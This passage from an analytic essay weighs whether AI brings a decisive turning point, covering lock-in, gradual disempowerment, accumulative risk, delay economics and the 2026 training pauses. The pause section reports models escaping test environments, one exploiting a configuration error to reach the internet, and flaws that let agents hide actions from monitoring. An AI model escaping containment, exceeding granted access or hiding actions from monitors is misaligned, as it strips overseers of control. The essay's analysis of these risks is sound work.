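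Goldstein and Salib are right that an early lead often fades, but in the example of Standard Oil, the government was strong enough to break the company up. MacAskill's scenario assumes that star systems are easy to defend. If they are, no court could enforce a break-up order against an owner who resisted. Trade might still move resources to better uses, as MacAskill acknowledges, but the first owners would set the terms. Liberal institutions can therefore prevent lock-in only if they survive the transition with enough power to enforce their decisions. Goldstein and Salib accept that those institutions may need radical changes, for example to deal with AI voters that can easily copy themselves.

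### Whether another civilisation would take our place

Even human extinction might be less irreversible than it appears. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, the chance would be above 50% that another species would evolve the intelligence to build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

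If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region stays empty. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as humanity would then value preventing extinction 75% less than if nobody could take our place, which is the reduction MacAskill gives as an example. The reduction would be smaller for someone who expected worse replacements.

Aliens could also limit how long any lock-in lasts. Hanson expects a power that ruled Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as people have had writing, so a regime that lasted until then would have determined nearly all of what people usually mean by the long-run future.

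## Irreversible change without an identifiable moment

Some researchers expect AI to cause permanent changes that nobody could date, because they would come from many small decisions to let AI do what people used to do. By contrast, if a government used AGI to lock in a constitution, the change would have a clear date. Other researchers expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but slowly enough for people to adapt. Both groups doubt that crossing any single capability threshold will settle the outcome.

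### How people could gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them simply by being needed. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and an idea needs people to repeat it. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

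Institutions depend less on people wherever AI does the work better or more cheaply. The argument does not require any AI to seek power, or AI capabilities to increase suddenly. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People also lose deliberate influence, since a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI.

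Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can produce, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology could thrive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies later adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

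People might grow richer during this process while losing their say in how society works, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, since humanity would have lost the ability to choose its own future.

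### A chain from wages to rights

The clearest chain of causes in *Gradual Disempowerment* runs through taxes:

1. AI does more of the work, so less of the economy's income goes to workers. In the United States, their share has stayed around 60% for over a century.
2. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from its citizens.
3. It gains less from educating people and keeping them productive, and loses less by ignoring them.
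4. To prevent poverty, it pays people an income out of AI profits. They now depend on the state more than it depends on them.
5. AI companies spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising for further automation.
6. If people protest, the government can use automated surveillance and policing, which do not rely on officers who might refuse orders.

The fourth step is also the most popular remedy for the first. Kulveit and colleagues call this remedy "shifting the burden" because it protects people's incomes by making them rely on the state just as the state has less reason to serve them.

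Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and tends to answer less to its citizens. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its large oil revenues, but its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. Democracies also treat pensioners generously because they vote, even though most do no paid work. But these countries still need younger workers, soldiers and officials, who might resist if a government stopped holding elections. The chain is therefore plausible where institutions are weak. Nobody knows whether strong institutions would survive it, because no state has yet replaced its taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

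### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong goals. In accumulative risk, no single AI system has to be capable of destroying civilisation, because many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

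Her scenario, "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who trust nobody, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

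The scenario contains a very visible moment, but Kasirzadeh argues that the same attack would have done less harm to a healthier society. Her choice of trigger makes this hard to judge, because under her theory a modest disturbance is enough once society is fragile, and a simultaneous attack on three continents is far from modest. Someone who believes in decisive risk could reasonably say that the attack was the decisive event.

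Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out social conflict and organised resistance, which have redirected other technologies. The criticism fits Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, in which nobody mounts an effective response for some fifteen years. It fits Kulveit and colleagues less well, because they argue that resistance puts countries at a disadvantage: those that limit AI fall behind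 those that do not. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of a technological singularity could itself cause a sudden break in society, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. The public's reaction could then produce a turning point with a clear date before AI had reached any particular capability threshold.

### AI as normal technology

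Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue against treating AGI as a milestone, hold an optimistic counterpart to this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control and whose largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor.

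*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from the development of products and from adoption by people and firms. Narayanan gives an example in a slide presentation with the same title. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses them is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and adaptation might eventually bring software tailored to each person. A breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the invention stage. Prospect cites two of the authors' reasons for expecting the later stages to be slow. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and developers of self-driving cars have had to deal with many unusual situations.

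Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many opportunities to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that people must manage gradual loss of control largely through how society integrates AI and meets basic needs. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about competition. They expect people and organisations to remain in charge and use the time they have, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put those who try at a disadvantage.

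The guide also cites a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027. He predicted the technology remarkably well but, as he has conceded, got the direction of its social effects wrong. This supports the claim that capability does not determine effects, but it provides little evidence about whether the effects will be slow.

### Evidence from 2026

Rapid progress in AI capabilities does not by itself refute the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about what happens between a capability and its effects, so they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 had won them readers. The relevant evidence is how fast people adopt AI and whether AI research can avoid the usual delays.

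Some observers saw nothing unusual in how people were adopting generative AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), a talk to historians in November, Lee Vinsel described its adoption as happening "in the most normal way imaginable". Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, recalled a technologist who told him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months, but California still had a housing crisis in 2026. These are impressions rather than measurements, and construction is especially hard to automate.

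Software is a tougher test for the theory, because AI is good at it and new code is easy to try. In June Narayanan and Kapoor argued that coding agents had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they published two case studies of AI agents attempting open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR's findings fit this pattern, as Anthropic's overall progress had sped up much less than its employees thought their own work had.

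Adoption inside Anthropic nevertheless took a few years rather than decades. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff writing their own code until 2023, copying short pieces from chatbots until 2025, and then using agents that could write entire files. Anthropic is an unusually easy case because it makes the tool and employs people who know how to use it. But the feedback loop behind the Sequence premise needs only AI companies to adopt AI, so hospitals and courts could take decades to adopt it without slowing the loop.

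*Lab vs. Life* explains the difference with two examples. After twenty years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars still could not use freeways or drive in snow when the essay appeared, because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing itself. AI research falls between the two, because companies can run experiments in their own data centres but have no quick way to score a research idea.

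Narayanan has since qualified his position on this point. The 2025 guide held that its reasoning would apply even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. His dispute with threshold theorists is now largely about the Sequence premise.

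Experts looking at the same progress disagree about that premise. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that AI will surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. In Lambert's view, this would make experiments much easier but would not make the models dramatically different. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, thinks the world is already in the early stages of the singularity.

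The essay's critics also question the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against its claims. Mounk raised a better objection when he told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal, even if it took decades. A slow change can be a change in kind, so slow diffusion does not by itself refute the Threshold premise.

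### What happens to the five premises

| Premise | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not needed in AI capability | In society's resilience rather than in AI | Rejected |
| Sequence | Not needed; pressure spreads between economy, state and culture | Not needed; disruptions reinforce one another | Rejected, barring a discontinuity |
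| Irreversibility | Kept | Kept | Lasting change, but no permanent loss of control |
| Window | Open now, with no known closing date | Open until society is too fragile | Open for decades |
| Timing | No date | 2040, as an illustration | Rejected |

A technology can be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be irreversible in one way. The adoption of electricity, one of their examples, is practically irreversible, but people can still change how they produce and regulate it. The optimistic view depends on AI leaving people similar choices.

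### Whether a gradual process has a point of no return

A threshold theorist can reply that slow change may still pass a point after which recovery fails. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". People need not notice that moment when it happens. Kulveit and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom, who similarly wrote in 2002 that near-term choices might put humanity on a track towards a catastrophe that took a long time to unfold.

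A simple model, of the kind ecologists use for fish stocks, shows how this could happen. Suppose h measures people's influence over society on a scale from 0 to 100, and automation removes 4 points a year. People win back 0.2 × h × (1 − h/100) points a year through elections, strikes and new laws. They regain little when h is high, because they have lost little, and little when h is low, because they have few ways left to regain influence.

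| Influence | Regained each year | Lost each year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.8 | 4 | −2.2 |
| 70 | 4.2 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4 | +1.0 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 4 | −0.8 |

Influence settles at about 72. If a crisis pushes it below about 28, it keeps falling until it reaches zero, even though automation has not sped up. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe.

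Gradual disempowerment corresponds to a rise in the annual loss. People can regain at most 5 points of influence a year, so if automation removes 5.1, their influence declines from any level. Starting from 72, it would take about 180 years to fall below 28. Cutting the loss back to 4 would stop the decline before then, but not after. If automation removed 10 points a year, people would have about eight years to make the same cut. No event would mark when the loss rose above 5 or when influence fell below 28.

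The numbers are invented, and the result depends on people becoming less able to recover influence as they lose it. If they resisted harder instead, as Jedlička's criticism suggests they might, there might be no point of no return. Workers in many countries did win the vote, but employers and armies needed them, and AI would remove that source of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring that could give early warning. One known sign of an approaching tipping point is slower recovery from small setbacks. In the model, people regain half of a small loss in about 4.5 years when automation removes 2 points a year, in 8 years when it removes 4, and in 24 when it removes 4.9. Researchers could check whether voters are taking longer to reverse unpopular laws, or wages are taking longer to recover after recessions.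 But they would need decades of data on comparable setbacks, and rapid automation could push society past the tipping point before the slowdown became visible.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of the economy, tracked separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Wages would be a poor guide, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Governments could also run drills in which a tax office or hospital works without AI for a week. A failed drill would reveal a dependence on AI while there might still be time to retrain staff. A successful drill would show that people could still do the work, but not that they could make a government or company give it back to them.

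## Whether there is a limited period in which to act

The Window premise turns a forecast about AI into a reason to act within a limited period. That reason disappears if people could act just as well later.

### When choices matter more than usual

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe institutions as stable for long stretches, with occasional brief phases in which much larger change is possible. Political scientists call these phases critical junctures, which the paper defines as relatively short periods in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen also compare how long the effects last with how long the juncture lasted. This ratio would be 25 if two years of decisions shaped the following fifty, and would have no upper limit if the decisions led to a permanent lock-in.

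Rapid change alone does not make a critical juncture, because people may have less influence over the result than they had before. When a river bursts its banks, a town changes more in a night than in the previous ten years, but the residents have less control than they had a week earlier, when they could still have raised the flood wall. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace is evidence of rapid change, but it doesn't show whether people now have more or less influence over the result.

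A critical juncture can also end with nothing changed, because people may consider an alternative and reject it. This makes the concept easy to abuse, since anyone can claim afterwards that everything might have gone differently. Researchers therefore have to show that the people in charge had real alternatives, and that choosing them would have led somewhere else. The political scientist Evan Lieberman argued that the constitution writers of Brazil and South Africa could have made other choices, which would have produced very different tax systems. He knew how both countries had turned out, while people who call the present a critical juncture have to guess how it will turn out.

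### Steering early, understanding late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes any such period hard to use. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars. The commission could act on dust, but nobody could yet foresee towns where people need a car to buy food.

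Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct later. Winter and Bullock give similar advice about AI in *Radical Optionality*. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, but they may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. Winter and Bullock want governments to start now on building the capacity to regulate AI, before they know which rules they need. An agency with trained inspectors could respond faster, though someone would still have to decide when it should act.

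The dilemma implies that the period for action has a beginning as well as an end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to explain why he supports a slowdown now but thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

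This is a good argument about laboratory research, but people could have used a pause in 2023 for other things. Governments don't need a deceptive model to draft a law or start negotiating a treaty. AI companies also had less money and fewer customers then, so they would have been easier to regulate.

### What a year's delay is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible. A government that waits can still develop the land later, but it can't bring the wilderness back after developing it. Waiting therefore has an extra value, now called option value, if the government may learn more in the meantime. This is true even if the government is indifferent to risk.

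Suppose a technology yields a total benefit of 50, including 5 in the first year, but has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150 instead.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn which case holds, deploy only if it is safe | 0.8 × 45 | 36 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 150 | 6 |

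The case for delay therefore depends on what might be learned, since waiting by itself only loses the first year's benefits. Delay can be worthwhile even if learning something is not certain. If there is a probability q of finding out during the year which case holds, and nothing is learned otherwise, waiting is worth 6 + 30q, which is more than 10 when q exceeds about 13%.

People could also spend the year making the technology safer. If they never find out which case holds but reduce the chance of the loss from 20% to 17%, waiting is worth about 12, which is again better than deploying now.

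The result depends on deployment being irreversible. If people could switch the technology off after a bad first year and limit the loss to 15, deploying immediately would be worth 37, slightly more than waiting for a perfect answer.

A real society can also choose partial deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns about its risks. In their model, gradual adoption is best, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt it inefficiently.

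Gradual adoption also lets people learn things about a system that they can learn only by using it. A drug company, for example, has to try a drug out to learn much about it. But a trial has to stay small for this to work, and a trial of an AI system that can copy itself to other computers might not stay small.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that rules which apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability gives AI companies a reason to use what they know about their own products to prevent harm. But it can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, and nobody could sue after an existential catastrophe.

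### Claims that the window is closing

In November, Common Dreams reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act before it was too late. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, responding to Alexandr Wang's post, said action "can't wait until 2027", which was then less than six weeks away.

Amodei had given more detail in September, when he worried that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He called this "pacing the frontier", and his essay links to a letter of the same name.

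Hinton's year is the time left for Congress to help, while Amodei's 6–12 months is the time until a particular danger might appear. A botnet of that size would be a disaster, but people could eventually clean up the infected computers, and laws passed afterwards would still be useful.

How long people have to act also depends on what they want to do. If a threshold is two years away, a company can still stop a training run in the last week. Work on a law that takes eighteen months to pass and come into force has to start within six months, and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would come too late.

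### The trouble with deadlines

Climate campaigners have more experience with arguments that time to act is running out. After the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, politicians and activists began to speak of a fixed deadline for decisive action. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) urged the IPCC to openly challenge the credibility of such a deadline. Harm from warming grows with each fraction of a degree, so no single year separates a safe climate from a lost one. People who believe in a deadline may accept emergency measures as it approaches, then give up or stop listening once it has passed.

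Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) describes a deadline that had just passed. In 2017, several prominent climate figures wrote in *Nature* that 2020 was crucial for reasons that had "more to do with physics than politics". They warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after that year. Emissions fell briefly during the pandemic and then rose to new records. The warning may well have been right about the most ambitious goal, but the deadline applied to a target, and cutting emissions after 2020 still prevented harm.

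If Hinton's year also passes without a visible disaster, many people will conclude that he was wrong about the danger, although he might have been wrong only about the date.

Some deadlines are real, however. A person bitten by a rabid dog can almost always avoid rabies by getting vaccinated promptly, but once symptoms appear, the disease is nearly always fatal. Symptoms usually take weeks or months to develop, and doctors can't predict exactly when they will start. A doctor would still be right to urge the patient to hurry, even though setting an exact deadline would be a mistake.

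An AI deadline is real if something would make later action useless rather than just harder. An AI that people could no longer control would do this, and so would a government with an enforced constitution. In both cases, uncertainty about the date is a reason to act early. Naming a year adds little to that reason and gives sceptics something to refute.

### What the pauses of 2026 showed

No leading AI company announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter calling for one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training on their own initiative, which is some evidence that companies can act.

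OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the second pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

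OpenAI therefore learned something useful even from this short delay, but the delay didn't show whether the repairs were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

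On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security but continued smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains.

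Outsiders have little way of checking Anthropic's reported delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic released its products as usual in the meantime. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much progress Anthropic gave up.

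The evidence that companies can pause together, or for long, is much weaker. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Earlier that month, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult.

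The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto Romero concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents, and a White House accord that encourages companies to admit evaluators. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

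### How much time the proposals would buy

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) considers 14 days wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

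Even 84 days overstates the setback, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/s) days, assuming that research speed alone determines when the next model arrives.

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
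|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore slows a strong feedback loop much more than a weak one, as intended. But if each new model doubled the speed of research, six waits of 90 days would provide about nine months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei's September essay called for before models reach critical levels.

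Others think a year or two is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

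Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn in a year. Amodei believes a year would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Nobody can measure how much work remains, since researchers don't yet know what a solution would look like.

A fixed-length pause also fits poorly with the economics, which favours waiting until people have learned enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development until the government had established safety regulations. The pause would therefore have no set end date, but the government could establish regulations before anyone had learned how to make AI safe.

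### What delay costs

Opponents of a slowdown argue that people would lose major benefits, because superintelligence could cure diseases, address climate change and end scarcity. Amodei also takes this loss seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths.

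In the worked example, people lose 5 by waiting. If waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, it remains the better choice unless people lose more than 37.5 of the total 50. If the chance of finding out is only 20%, deploying now is better once the loss exceeds 7.5. People would lose less from a slowdown that affects only new models than from a ban, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, proposes slowing only the largest training runs and leaving smaller laboratories and businesses free.

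The other common objection is that a rival would use the time to get ahead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If a less careful rival deployed the same technology during the year, with a 30% chance of the loss instead of 20%, the expected value would be −10. If waiting were certain to reveal the danger, it would still be the better choice as long as the chance of a rival deploying first was below about 57%. But if waiting had only a 20% chance of revealing anything, a 10% chance of a rival deploying first would be enough to make it the worse choice.

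The objection is therefore strong against a long unilateral pause in which researchers learn little, but it weakens as the pause gets shorter and they learn more. It does not apply to a pause that every serious rival joins and can verify. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. If Amodei would still refuse, his case against a pause depends on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei’s essay.

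## How likely it is that the turning point is now

The case for acting soon also depends on the Timing premise, which holds that the crossing is near. People in many periods have believed they lived at the decisive moment, and nearly all seem to have been wrong. In the third century BC Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes him to show that people overrate the events they see most clearly, usually those of their own time.

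Li Si was only partly wrong. Qin conquered its rivals, and although the dynasty soon fell, China had emperors until 1912. He was right that the opportunity was unusual, but many later events also mattered to China. Most people who overrate their own time probably make this smaller error of mistaking an important period for one that determines everything after it.

The long record of false alarms is also weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than it looks. If such a prediction had come true, nobody would be alive to look back on it, so people can find only failed ones. The record is stronger evidence against predictions of permanent rule, because people would have survived to see one come true.

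### Parfit's claim and MacAskill's definition

Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He pointed to the speed of scientific change over the previous two centuries and to people's growing power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity survived this dangerous period, its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk in Oxford he added that, if no other intelligent beings exist, this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe. MacAskill notes that Parfit hardly argued for the claim in print.

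MacAskill makes the claim precise by asking whether a donor should spend money now or invest it. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares mainly about the long-run future needs a strong reason to spend it now, such as unusually good opportunities.

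Under this definition, influence depends on what people could achieve with the knowledge they have. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have steered him away from politics, would have been highly influential even if they did nothing. MacAskill calls a time pivotal, rather than influential, if a hunter-gatherer's choice determined the future of the species but they had no way of knowing this.

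AI could settle the long-run future this century without making anyone alive now influential, if nobody understands it well enough to change the result. Fatalists about AI believe something close to this. MacAskill argues against people who accept both Timing and Window, and think that what they do now matters more than what anyone could do later.

William MacAskill's version of the hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He suggests that "among the very most influential" could mean in the top million.

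### The base-rate argument

A prior is the probability given to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. MacAskill sets his prior using what Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were random members of the whole population. Someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's hundred funniest people. Similarly, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million.

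Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures that strength by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this factor gives the odds after seeing the evidence. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million.

For comparison, MacAskill estimates a factor of about 3 for a well-run randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. The arguments for an imminent turning point are mostly informal, concern future events, and had received little close criticism from outsiders when he wrote. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than such a trial, let alone three million times as much.

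Fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would be enough, because their factors multiply to about 14 million. But the evidence about AI is far from independent. Much of it comes from the same few companies, and one mistaken assumption, such as about how well benchmark scores reflect real ability, could undermine many pieces at once.

MacAskill also finds the hypothesis "fishy", not just improbable. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, but only a perfectly sorted pack makes people doubt it was shuffled, because they can think of another explanation. The belief that one lives at the hinge of history could also be explained by poor reasoning.

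Suppose that 1% of the hundred trillion people wrongly conclude at some point that they are among the million most influential. Then a trillion people are mistaken and at most a million are right, so someone who knows only that they hold this belief should be almost certain that it is false. MacAskill expects such mistakes because present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people who want more action against extinction, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger.

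However, people have more evidence than the fact that they hold the belief. For example, they know that humanity has not yet left its planet, whereas nearly everyone in a civilisation spread across the galaxy would know that theirs had. The prior also depends heavily on the exact claim.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| People now are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | About 100,000 trillion |
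| The same, out of a hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | About 10 million |
| The same, out of a hundred billion born in the next thousand years | 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| This century is the most influential of the next ten | 1 in 10 | None |

MacAskill's estimate of a trillion trillion is for a civilisation that settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way. He also considers limiting the comparison to the next thousand years, since donors may be unable to pass resources on for much longer than that. Even with that limit, he thinks the claim is unlikely, because most reasons for considering the present special apply about equally to the next few centuries.

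The claim about centuries is closest to the Timing premise, which concerns a period rather than a select group of people, and the base-rate argument does little to weaken it. The argument is much stronger against the view that the present will decide everything that follows. MacAskill attributes this view to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He does not think they can instead claim that the present is only one of many enormously influential times, because on their account superintelligence is the decisive event for all later civilisation.

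### How a short future changes the prior

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill changed the subject by assuming that humanity will survive and spread. If people knew humanity would survive, they would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century. Parfit called the period decisive because he thought humanity might not survive it. Mogensen suggests that the hypothesis should require only an astronomical *expected* number of future people, which allows for a substantial chance of early extinction.

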